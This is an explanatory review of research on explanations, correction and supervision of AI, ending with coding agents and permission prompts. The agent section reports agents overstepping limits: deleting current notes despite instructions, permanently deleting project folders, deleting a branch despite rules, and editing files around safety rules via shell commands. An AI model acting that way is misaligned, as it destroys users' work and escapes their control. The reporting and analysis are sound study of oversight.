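Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but their figures support this only for the one-sided argument. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw no explanation, and they accepted many more right ones.

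The researchers also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since half the answers were wrong, it works out as:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ (right answers accepted + wrong answers accepted)

For the full reasoning, this is 54.0 ÷ (75.0 + 54.0), or 41.9%, compared with 47.3% for people who saw only the answer. Arguments for and against did best, at 40.9%. Only they and the summary clearly improved people's handling of both right and wrong answers, and the summary's effects were smaller. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements.

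People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as useful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, and the full reasoning in only 56.5%. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it could not have shown how the first model reached its answer. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged correctly only 55.8% of the time, little better than chance.

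Some flaws in written reasoning are much easier to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI's verdict and its reasoning. They planted a flaw in most of the reasoning and asked people directly whether it contained an error. People reported an error for 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details but only 39.4% of missing steps. Since 15.5% of people also reported an error in sound reasoning, some of those who reported one when a step was missing were probably guessing.

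This is a problem because missing steps were also the most common flaw in the untampered reasoning of AI models. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they trusted the system. Trust was closely tied to whether people agreed with the verdict. No group saw a verdict without reasoning, so the experiment shows which flaws people miss but not whether they would have been better off seeing only the verdict.

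### Which information helps whom

How much people already know about a subject seems to change what they can use. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants said before each problem whether they could solve it. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Could the person solve it? | Answer alone | Full reasoning | Summary | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
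| Knew the answer at once | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| Perhaps, with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
| No | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation or a short one, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. Everyone else did better with more explanation. Few participants knew any answers immediately, so the results in the top row are especially uncertain.

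A plain layout may work best for finding the exact step where an AI's reasoning goes wrong. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same model's reasoning in six layouts, sometimes with a planted error. With ordinary step-by-step text, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged sound reasoning 7.7% of the time. With a layout that gave a plan before carrying it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet 13 people preferred the planned layout overall, while 11 preferred the plain one. A company that chose between the two by asking users would probably pick the one that is worse for catching errors.

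People can be told how far to trust an answer without being told how the model reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which telling people how uncertain a model was helped them spot unreliable advice and reduced overreliance. But in an earlier experiment that Palod and colleagues describe, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy without making their decisions more accurate, because people still couldn't tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

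Sources let people check an AI's answers. In the 2025 study by Kim and others, people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. At the kitchen shop, a link to the help page behind each answer would show the manager which page to delete. The customer might not open the link, just as Jake Moffatt did not open the one in the Air Canada chatbot's answer.

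## Which matters more, seeing how an AI works or being able to correct it?

Being able to correct an AI seems to matter more, at least for whether people choose to use it. In one experiment, correction also made people less frustrated with a weak model, while explanations made them more frustrated. But correcting mistakes takes work, and people who have to do it can end up trusting the AI less. Having too many things to adjust can also overwhelm them. Visibility still matters because people can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed. Few experiments vary both visibility and control, and most of those use simple models that forecast numbers or sort emails.

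### Seeing into a forecast or adjusting it

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* reports an experiment that varied visibility and control separately. The 280 participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for predicting how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, using six facts such as the temperature and the time of day. Demand averaged 190 bikes an hour, and a model using the same six facts was off by about 80. The model added up a separate effect for each fact. About half the participants saw graphs of these effects, which together showed the model's whole logic.

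Some participants could not change the model's forecasts, some could change each one by up to 50 bikes, and some could change them freely. People in the first two groups also chose beforehand whether to use the model. Of those who could not change its forecasts, 51.1% chose it, compared with 73.9% of those who could change them by up to 50 bikes. This is close to the result of the original adjustable forecast experiments. Seeing the model's logic made no significant difference: 63.9% of people who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't.

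The table shows how many bikes people's final predictions missed by on average, including the predictions of people who rejected the model.

| What people could change | Saw the model's logic | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Each forecast by up to 50 bikes | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Each forecast by any amount | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Control reduced errors, probably because more people used the model. People who saw the graphs did a little better in every row, but this could be due to chance. The gap was largest for people who could change nothing. Some of them had rejected the model and predicted alone, so the graphs may simply have taught them how weather affects cycling. If visibility and control helped each other, the gap should have been largest for people who could act on the graphs. The researchers found no interaction between the two in the errors, but they didn't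 test for one in people's choice of model, so visibility and control might still have affected each other's influence on that choice.

The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from visibility. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect such a small effect on errors, or about 2,000 to compare two groups directly. The estimated effects on the share of people choosing the model are also imprecise. With a 95% margin of error, the graphs could have lowered that share by 11 percentage points or raised it by 18, while the option to adjust raised it by between 9 and 37 points.

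The study's design also put visibility at a disadvantage. Participants saw the graphs once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the graphs described the model in general, not individual forecasts. But everyone had to type a sentence about what they could or could not change. An explanation beside each forecast might have had more influence.

### Faults that people could see but not fix

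Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, asked people about their frustration with a model that labelled emails "hockey" or "baseball". In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed 20 emails while imagining that they were sorting their boss's email. Half saw an explanation highlighting the three words that had most influenced the label. A third of the participants could give the model no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named three words in each email that the model should pay attention to.

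The model in the first experiment was about 75% accurate, and the one in the second about 95%. Afterwards, people rated how much they agreed with a statement that began "I would feel frustrated if I were to use this model". The table shows the share who agreed at least slightly.

| What people could correct | Weaker model, no explanation | Weaker model, explanation | Better model, no explanation | Better model, explanation |
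|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 73% | 7% | 23% |
| The label | 27% | 62% | 20% | 27% |
| The words | 23% | 48% | 20% | 10% |

With the weaker model, explanations clearly increased frustration and both kinds of correction clearly reduced it, so the worst combination was an explanation with no way to correct anything. Being unable to correct the model did not make explanations more frustrating, however. Explanations raised the share of frustrated people by 23 percentage points among those who could correct nothing, 35 among those who could correct labels and 25 among those who could suggest words. The statistical test also showed no interaction between explanation and correction. The combination seems to be especially unpleasant because it has two separate sources of frustration, the explanation and the inability to correct the model.

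People's comments suggest that the explanations annoyed them by exposing how bad the model was. Among those who saw explanations, 81% thought the weaker model wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't. Both groups saw five wrong labels among 20 emails, but people with explanations could also see that the model was relying on odd words, even when its label was right.

Trust followed the same pattern as frustration, falling when users saw explanations and rising when they could correct the model. Lower trust may have been the better response to a model that got a quarter of its emails wrong.

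People were less frustrated overall with the better model (2.64 on a seven-point scale, against 3.90), and neither explanations nor correction reliably changed their frustration with it. The differences in the right-hand half of the table may be chance, since each group had only about 30 people. The one reliable difference in trust was that people trusted the better model less when they had to suggest words without seeing an explanation than when they had neither explanations nor correction. They may not have understood why a model that was nearly always right needed their help.

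Almost everyone wanted to be able to give feedback, rating its importance above 6 out of 7 in both experiments. Many people also expected the model to improve without feedback. Of those who gave the weaker model no feedback, 53% thought it would correctly handle an email it had previously got wrong. The model had learned nothing in the meantime, so they would probably have been disappointed if they had kept using it.

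The ratings are limited as evidence about frustration because people predicted how they would feel in a job they didn't have, and they never found out whether their corrections worked. The researchers told them that the model would learn from their feedback after the 20 emails, but did not update it during the experiment.

### When making corrections lowers trust

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports the opposite result for trust. Its 153 participants saw three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes where a system had supposedly detected human faces. Some had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and believed the system learned from this between rounds. The others only said whether each result was right, and believed their answers went to the researchers.

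In reality, the researchers had made all the boxes by hand and planned the mistakes. Everyone saw 18 photographs with errors, but the order varied, so accuracy over the three rounds rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the differences between people. The experiment did not measure frustration.

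Part of the conflict with the email study arises because participants had different things in mind when they answered. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performed reliably, which was about what people had just seen. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model with their boss's emails, so participants could imagine an improved model. Of those who had suggested words for the weaker model, 76% expected it to get better. But they rated its current ability to tell the two sports apart lower than people who gave no feedback did, which agrees with Honeycutt and colleagues' result.

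Attention to errors may also play a part, but noticing them isn't enough to explain the result. In both studies, the comparison groups gave the system no feedback but still judged every item for the researchers. The difference may come from the effort of giving feedback. In the face experiment, participants could quickly approve a correct photograph but had to redraw the boxes on a wrong one, which probably made the mistakes more memorable. In the email study, people gave a label or three words for every message, even those the model had got right, so the work did not draw special attention to its mistakes.

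People who saw accuracy rise were more likely than those who saw it stay the same to agree that the system used their corrections properly. But making corrections still lowered their trust, possibly because a detector that is 90% accurate left them with three more photographs to fix in the last round. People who are only promised an improvement don't have to correct the errors that remain after it.

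Participants in the face experiment also had to correct every mistake, while users of many real tools can choose whether to. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that optional feedback might affect trust differently. *When AI moderates online content* (2022) reports an experiment with 676 people on detecting hate speech and suicidal thoughts. Being able to give the algorithm feedback raised trust by increasing their sense of agency. The returns clerk may like being able to edit a chatbot's drafts, but each correction also reminds her that the chatbot makes mistakes.

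### More controls than people can use

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* tested what happens when people can alter the parts of a forecast as well as the result. Its 230 participants reviewed two-week sales forecasts for three food products, based on data from the retailer Walmart. The model added four parts together:

forecast = general level of sales + effect of the time of year + effect of the weekday + effect of special events

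The forecast for one product on Monday 30 May 2016, Memorial Day in the United States, was 72 − 28.4 − 16.5 + 43.1, or about 70 sales. Everyone could drag a single day's forecast up or down. One group saw only the forecasts, another also saw the parts that were added to make them, and a third could change those parts too. Someone in the third group who thought the model underestimated Monday sales could raise the Monday effect, which would raise the forecast for every Monday.

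| What people saw and could change | Satisfaction score | Forecasts left alone | Error compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the forecast | 5.13 | 14% | 7% higher |
| Also saw its parts | 4.74 | 22% | 5% higher |
| Could also change the parts | 4.31 | 38% | 8% higher |

The satisfaction score combines people's ratings of how well they understood the model, how useful the tool was, how much they could use their intuition and how satisfied they were with their forecasts. People who could change the parts scored reliably lower than those who saw only the forecast. The differences in error could be due to chance.

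People who could change the model's parts reported understanding it least, although they had the same information as people who could only see the parts. People who saw no parts reported understanding it best. Working with the parts may have shown people how much they didn't know. Both groups that saw the parts left many comments asking for more time, practice or explanation.

The extra controls also allowed bigger mistakes. Four of the five largest adjustments came from people who could change the parts, and all four had changed the parts rather than adjusting individual days. People who could see the parts but not change them altered the forecasts less than people who saw only the result. Seeing the parts seems to have made people more cautious. Being able to change them seems to have made some people hesitate and allowed others to make large mistakes.

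This was a hard test for adjustable parts because participants earned a bonus for improving the model's forecasts but had little chance of doing so, since they had no information that the model lacked. The simplest version also took less time for similar pay, which may have attracted more experienced online workers. A trained sales manager who knows about next week's promotion might make much better use of the extra controls.

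### Correcting the explanation itself

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, put the explanation and the correction in the same place. In explanatory debugging, a program shows the reasons for its prediction, and the user corrects those reasons. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts emails into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It considers how many emails each folder already holds and how common each word is in them:

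odds of baseball = (baseball emails ÷ hockey emails) × (how many times likelier each known word is in baseball emails, multiplied together)

In a made-up example, an email about a hockey player nicknamed Tiger contains two words in the program's vocabulary, "player" and "tiger". The hockey and baseball folders are the same size, and "player" is equally common in both, but "tiger" is three times as common in baseball emails because of the Detroit Tigers. The odds are 1 × 1 × 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of baseball.

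1. The user opens the email and sees that the program is 75% confident that it belongs under baseball. "Tiger" appears in large green letters because it favours baseball, and a bar chart shows that the folders are the same size.
2. She notices that the program is ignoring the word "ice". When she types it in, the screen shows how many emails contain it, so she can tell whether it is worth adding.
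3. She adds "ice" and drags up its hockey bar until the word is six times as likely in hockey emails. The odds of baseball fall to about 3 × 1/6, or 1 to 2.
4. The prediction changes to hockey, with about 67% confidence, and the email's row turns grey to mark the change. Arrows show where the program has become more or less confident about other emails.
5. If her change has sent other emails to the wrong folder, she can undo it.

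Had she only been able to move the email to the hockey folder, the program might have learned that "tiger" is a hockey word.

In an experiment with 77 people, 40 used this version for half an hour and 37 used one without explanations, where they could only label emails. People with the full version later scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the program worked, compared with 10.4 for the others. They also labelled far fewer emails (47 on average, against 182), yet their programs sorted better, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers let the programs use every word in the labelled emails instead of a short list, the label-only group's programs scored 0.94 and the others 0.87. Labelling may work better for someone with plenty of examples and time.

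People rated the full version as more helpful (4.8 out of 6, against 4.3) and did not find it more work. The workload questionnaire includes a question about frustration, but Kulesza and colleagues do not report those answers separately. In the comments, one person with the label-only version found it annoying because he "didn't know what it was basing its predictions off of". Another, who had the full version, wrote, "I felt in control of all the settings."

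People in this experiment got either both the explanations and the extra controls or neither, so we can't tell which of them helped. Smith-Renner and colleagues found some evidence on this when they applied people's feedback to their weaker model after their experiment. Suggested words raised its accuracy to 86.2% and corrected labels to 83.6%, and whether people had seen explanations made almost no difference. But most people already know which words suggest hockey, whereas the shop manager doesn't know why his chatbot says 60 days, so he has much more to gain from an explanation.

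Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations without a way to correct them would frustrate people, who would see what was wrong but not how to fix it. The later email study only partly supports this prediction, because explanations of the weaker model also frustrated people who could make corrections.

### Editing a language model's reasoning

Explanatory debugging is harder with a language model. EluciDebug's words and bars are part of its calculation, so moving a bar has a definite effect. A language model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and editing that reasoning may not change the answer as the user expects. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) notes that users' corrections seldom produce an immediate change in behaviour that the user can inspect. *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) describes a prototype that showed which parts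 of a prompt had influenced which parts of the answer and let people regenerate one section at a time, but they still wanted deeper insight.

People may not feel in control of an AI's reasoning, even if they can edit it, when they can't find the part that matters. In an experiment for *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), 16 people asked the DeepSeek-R1 model about a personal dilemma, such as whether to confront a friend who kept eating their food. Each person tried two versions, both of which let them edit the model's reasoning before it wrote a final answer. One showed the reasoning as plain text. The other, called Hippo, arranged it as a tree of topics and prompted the user for input where that might help.

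People rated their control over the AI's reasoning at 5.75 out of 7 when it was shown as a tree and 4.19 when it was shown as plain text. One participant knew that the text was editable but said, "I don't know where to start." The tree made the reasoning easier to follow, but it also asked questions that prompted people to take part, so the layout may not explain the whole difference in ratings. Satisfaction with the final answer did not differ reliably between the two.

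Asking users for too much input can also frustrate them. While developing Hippo, the researchers found that similar questions from different branches frustrated users, so they filtered out duplicates. One participant still felt that a model that needed to check with her so often was "not that good".

*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) made the user's reasoning editable instead of the model's. The system turns what someone says about a plan into a diagram, which might show that group size affects the type of accommodation and therefore the budget. The 12 people who tried it reported more trust and a greater sense of agency than with an ordinary chat. Because the diagram let them both see and change more, the comparison can't separate the effect of visibility from that of control.

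A larger experiment tested whether people could correct a model. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had 80 people check a language model's solutions to four maths problems. Two of the solutions were wrong, and people who spotted a mistake could explain it and the model would try again. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning was shown to 43 people. The other 37 saw separate steps that each made sense alone, with links to the earlier steps they depended on.

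People found the separate steps easier to use than ordinary reasoning (6.09 out of 7, against 5.69) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43), but did not trust the model reliably more. They also judged slightly fewer solutions correctly (62% against 68%), though this could be chance. Of the 37 people who saw separate steps, 13 recognised any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary reasoning. Among the people who recognised a mistake, corrections led to a right answer 36% of the time with the separate steps and 60% with the ordinary text, but these groups are too small for a reliable comparison. The new format made the reasoning about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefits of the clearer structure.

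A short explanation that the shop manager can act on would probably be more useful to him than a complete one. Each answer could link to its source page, with a button beside the link that removes the page and reruns the question. He would then see at once whether the answer had changed to 30.

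## What do people need to see and control when an AI agent acts for them?

Before an AI agent acts, people need to know what it may do and which of their limits the software will enforce. Afterwards, they need an accurate list of what it changed and a way to undo those changes. Coding agents offer many settings, but some users discover what a setting covers only after something has gone wrong. Asking permission for every step helps less than it seems to, because people soon approve nearly everything. In user studies, people mostly want control over the few actions they can't undo. The evidence comes from incident reports, small studies and one company's data about its own product, and little of it measures frustration.

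### What changes when a tool acts

A person can ignore a bad answer. If the refund chatbot drafts a reply with the wrong date, the returns clerk can delete the draft. But suppose the shop manager asks an AI agent to delete outdated help pages and email 300 customers who received the wrong return period. If the agent deletes the warranty page by mistake, he has to notice that the page is gone, stop the agent before it deletes anything else, and find a copy. If the agent sends the wrong email, he can't take it back and can only apologise to the customers.

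Each of these steps can fail on its own. The manager might spot the mistake but not know how to stop the agent, or stop it and find that he has no backup. He also has less time than people in the forecasting experiments did. They accepted or changed the model's number before it was used, whereas an agent may finish before anyone looks.

### Thirty cases of lost control

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, examined 30 cases in which a coding agent crossed a limit its user relied on, or the user tried and failed to stop it or recover. Users had described the cases on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Fourteen involved Anthropic's Claude Code, 12 OpenAI's Codex and four Google's Gemini CLI. For each case, Yan compared the limit the user relied on with what the software enforced.

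| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent used one file tool |
| The person took a written instruction for an enforced rule | 5 | An agent deleted current notes without showing the list first |
| The person did not know that the tool could do something | 5 | A background feature woke a computer display 42 times in one night |
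| A control that the person understood correctly failed | 3 | An agent deleted part of a project despite a rule against it |

In one of the 17 cases, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in files inside a project's subfolders. This was a documented feature, so the user expected the rules to apply whenever the agent worked in those folders.

1. The agent was in auto mode, which told it to prefer shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) for reading and writing files.
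2. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a dedicated file-reading tool, so it edited files without them.
3. One of its commands put an invisible character into a text file and corrupted it.
4. The corrupted file went into the project's history and its backups.
5. Days later, the user noticed that the program tracking the project's changes no longer treated the file as text. Restoring it from backup brought the corruption back.

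Yan counts this as a visibility problem because the rule loader worked as designed. Someone could fairly call it a broken control instead, since the documentation led the user to expect protection and the product's own instructions steered the agent around it. The split between 17 and three depends on judgements like this. Either way, a message that no rules applied to the edit would have given the user a chance to act.

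Poor visibility can also block work that people want done. Some Codex Desktop users had given the agent full access and set it never to ask for approval. When they authorised it to delete particular files and folders of temporary data, the program refused, showing only the message "blocked by policy". The message didn't name the policy, and the users couldn't approve the deletions because they had turned approval requests off. One user decompiled the app, turning it back into readable code, and found that a hidden setting had overridden the one on screen. Yan did not measure the users' frustration.

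Nobody in the 30 cases described noticing a problem before the action began. Nine noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. Three of the cases ended in critical or irreversible damage, and another 14 in damage that was more than minor. Yan chose cases in which something had already gone wrong, so a programmer who spotted a dangerous command and refused it would not appear among them.

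The study can't show how common these failures are because Yan deliberately looked for well-documented incidents. Yan used a script to rank 1,161 reports and made decisions on only 106. The last batch still contained new technical faults, so other kinds of failure probably exist. For 12 of the 30 cases, the only evidence of what happened inside the tool is the user's own account. Yan sorted all the cases alone, with an AI assistant suggesting categories, and did not do a planned consistency check.

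### Written instructions and enforced rules

A written instruction is text given to the model, which may not follow it. An enforced rule is code that blocks a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. People often want the same result from both, such as being asked before anything is deleted, and may not know which one they have.

One Gemini CLI user told the agent to leave recent files alone, find old unused ones and show them before deleting anything. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, which had no backup. Another commenter pointed out that the instruction had no punctuation and was easy to misread. A confirmation step built into the software would have given the user a chance to catch the mistake even if the model misread the instruction. Ignored instructions were also the most common failure in the programming sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed.

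An agent's past behaviour doesn't guarantee how it will act later. In one session, a Claude Code agent put files in the trash, where the user could get them back. Later in the same session, it tried to move some folders, but the move failed because the destination wasn't empty. It then permanently deleted the originals, and the user lost five project folders.

Enforced rules are safer, but only if the software applies them to every way an agent can act. Another Gemini CLI user wrote rules against dangerous commands, including deleting a branch (a separate line of work on a project). The program listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice because the program did not enforce the rules for shell commands. The user recovered the branch from an online copy.

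In its release notes for Claude Code, Anthropic (2026) describes a setting, added in October, that blocks edits outside the agent's working folders. The note lists three file-editing tools that the setting restricts. It doesn't mention shell commands, which can also change files, so a careful user would test whether the setting covers them.

After incidents like these, some of the people in Yan's cases stopped relying on the agent to follow instructions and chose safeguards they could inspect. One added a check that runs before a helper agent changes any file, and another moved rules to a place where they would always load. Similarly, instead of telling the agent never to delete the warranty page, the shop manager could remove its permission to delete anything in that folder. He should still test this on a spare page first.

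### What newcomers want from an agent

Most of the people in Yan's cases were experienced programmers. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who had never used an AI agent try OpenAI's Operator or a rival called Manus. Each spent an hour on two tasks, such as planning a holiday, making slides or deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

Participants generally completed the tasks and rated the agents well, with average usability scores of 70 to 91 out of 100 across the combinations of agent and task. Yet 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent because it was a bot. Operator usually froze without showing an error message. Some people didn't notice that anything was wrong, and others blamed their computer or their own lack of knowledge. People with a fake feed slider blamed themselves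 in much the same way.

Several participants wanted more control while the agent was working. One said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." Both agents already let people take over the computer, but this confused some participants. When Operator asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, one participant thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". A button labeled "Sign in, then hand back" might have prevented the misunderstanding.

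Some participants wanted to see only the final result, while others wanted progress updates so they could keep an eye on the agent. People in both groups found the activity logs hard to read because important steps looked the same as trivial ones. The researchers deliberately chose simple tasks and did not compare the agents with ordinary chatbots, so the study shows where people struggled but not how much of the difficulty is specific to agents.

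*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) tested which actions people want to approve. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT but had little experience of letting an AI act for them. After each task they gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| Task | How well it went | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
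|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students raised the concern that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Even a student who had told the agent to send it wanted to review it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", the regret that an agent acted without authorisation even when it did the job competently.

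The students also rated the email as the least successful task, so poorer work may explain some of the drop in trust. It is less likely to explain all of the increase in how much they wanted to approve the agent's work. Students wanted less say over the assignment check, even though its stakes were higher because an error could mean submitting the wrong file for a grade. The agent only named the file and left them to submit it. The email couldn't be unsent, reached someone else and reflected on the student, and the researchers acknowledge they can't tell which of these mattered most.

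Users need to be told about some unexpected actions but don't need to approve them. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder. The file did no harm, and a one-line note giving its location would probably have been enough.

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Apple. The researchers drew up a list of design questions by looking at nine existing agents and, according to Apple's page on the study, interviewing eight practitioners. They then asked 20 people to give an agent tasks on a holiday rental or shopping website. The agent was really a researcher in another room, who could make mistakes on purpose. Some tasks went well, some went wrong, and others involved a payment or a conversation with another person.

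Participants wanted the agent's actions to be always visible on the screen, but they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch every step, since watching would save them little time. One pointed out that a stop button isn't enough for someone who is looking away. They wanted the agent to do the routine work and pause before anything irreversible, such as buying something they couldn't cancel. One suggested that people might soon let an agent pay for a pizza but hesitate over a larger purchase.

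Participants also wanted to know when the agent departed from a plan they had approved. If it took a wrong turn, they wanted to go back one step without starting again, and some asked to see the options it had passed over so they would know how far back to go. They wanted more detail when the agent used unfamiliar websites, even when little was at stake. All 20 participants worked at one large technology company and already knew something about agents, and they were partly imagining how they would use one in daily life. Other people might want more warnings or might not know which ones to ask for.

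### Why people stop reading permission requests

If an agent asks before each action, people have a say over everything it does, but they can stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But many people also try to avoid the requests. About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

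Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

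Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI system that looks for destructive or irreversible actions and actions outside the user's project. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked in the same experiment, and a check can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more of everything. The company also published these results while explaining why it was making the check the default in place of manual approval. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without some form of fatigue.

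A permission request can therefore make people feel in control without giving them much real control. It can also make them easier to blame, like the returns clerk's "approve" button.

Approving a plan may be more useful than approving individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. People see a plan once, before the work starts, and can object to the overall approach. But Anthropic's figures don't come from an experiment, and someone may reject a plan because they want an extra feature, not because they have noticed a danger. A fair test would hide the same dangerous action in a plan for one group and in an individual request for another.

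Even users who read an agent's plan carefully can't approve actions that aren't in it. The agent that deleted five project folders did so after its original move had failed. Apple's participants wanted to hear about changes of plan, which would cover this case if the agent reported the change before acting on it.

The automated check deals with some of these surprises. When it blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The check can also block something the user wants, so people need a way to see and reverse its decisions. Anthropic's notes for an earlier version describe a list of recently blocked actions that users can retry themselves.

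### How experienced users supervise an agent

Close supervision made more sense with earlier agents, which needed it more. Cat Wu of Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison about reading every permission prompt "extremely carefully" when Claude Code first came out, and often saying no.

Anthropic later studied how people supervised Claude Code. Newer users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual.

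These users seem to have replaced permission requests with monitoring. Part of the rise in interruptions may come from this change, because someone who approves each step can reject one without interrupting the agent. The figures also leave out people who gave up on the agent before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caution that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit them, since manual approval was the default.

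### When Claude Code stopped showing file names

People who supervise an agent by interrupting it need to see what it is doing. In early 2026, Anthropic shortened Claude Code's default display, replacing the names of the files it read with a line such as "Read 3 files". Many developers objected, and Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied at length on Hacker News, under the username bcherny.

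Cherny argued that agents now work for minutes, hours or even days, and that users had complained of being overwhelmed by the output. He wrote that most users preferred the new display, which Anthropic had tried internally for over a month, but acknowledged that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users".

The developers who objected had used the file names to decide when to step in. One said that seeing the names had often made it possible to interrupt the agent and give it more context, which avoided wasted work. A chief technology officer wanted to check the names in the first three seconds and, once the agent was looking in the right place, turn to something else. A file with "payment" in its name, for example, might belong to an unrelated part of the business. Another developer asked what anyone could do with the information that Claude had read two files.

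The change took away visibility, which also made the agent harder to control. Developers could still interrupt it, but they were less able to tell when they should.

A commenter who relies on a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, wrote, "Sighted users lost convenience. I lost the ability to trust the tool." The commenter told Boris Cherny that users can't glance at spoken output. The short display gave too little information, and the detailed one read out far too much.

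To solve this, Cherny changed Claude Code's "verbose mode" to show file names but hide most other details, which people could open with a keyboard shortcut. Some developers still rejected it because they remembered the old verbose mode, and Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. In a later discussion, he explained that the display also hid the model's "thinking" because most people didn't look at it, and that a setting would bring summaries back. At least one developer had found the thinking useful because the agent sometimes planned to check something and then didn't.

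Several commenters said they were frustrated, which is more direct evidence of frustration than most studies of agents contain. But people who liked the shorter display had little reason to comment, so the complaints don't prove Cherny wrong. He also gave no figures for how many users preferred the shorter display. It may suit most people and still remove information that others need to supervise the agent.

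### What the screen should tell people

Yan proposes that agents should show where a permission applies, what happened when someone stopped the agent, and what a recovery will restore. These ideas still need testing, but the incidents give good reasons for each.

People need to know which actions a permission covers, how long it lasts, and whether the software enforces the limit or the limit is only an instruction to the model. They also need to see the full action before they approve it. In Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions, users can no longer approve a command they can't read in full, even if the window is just too short to show it.

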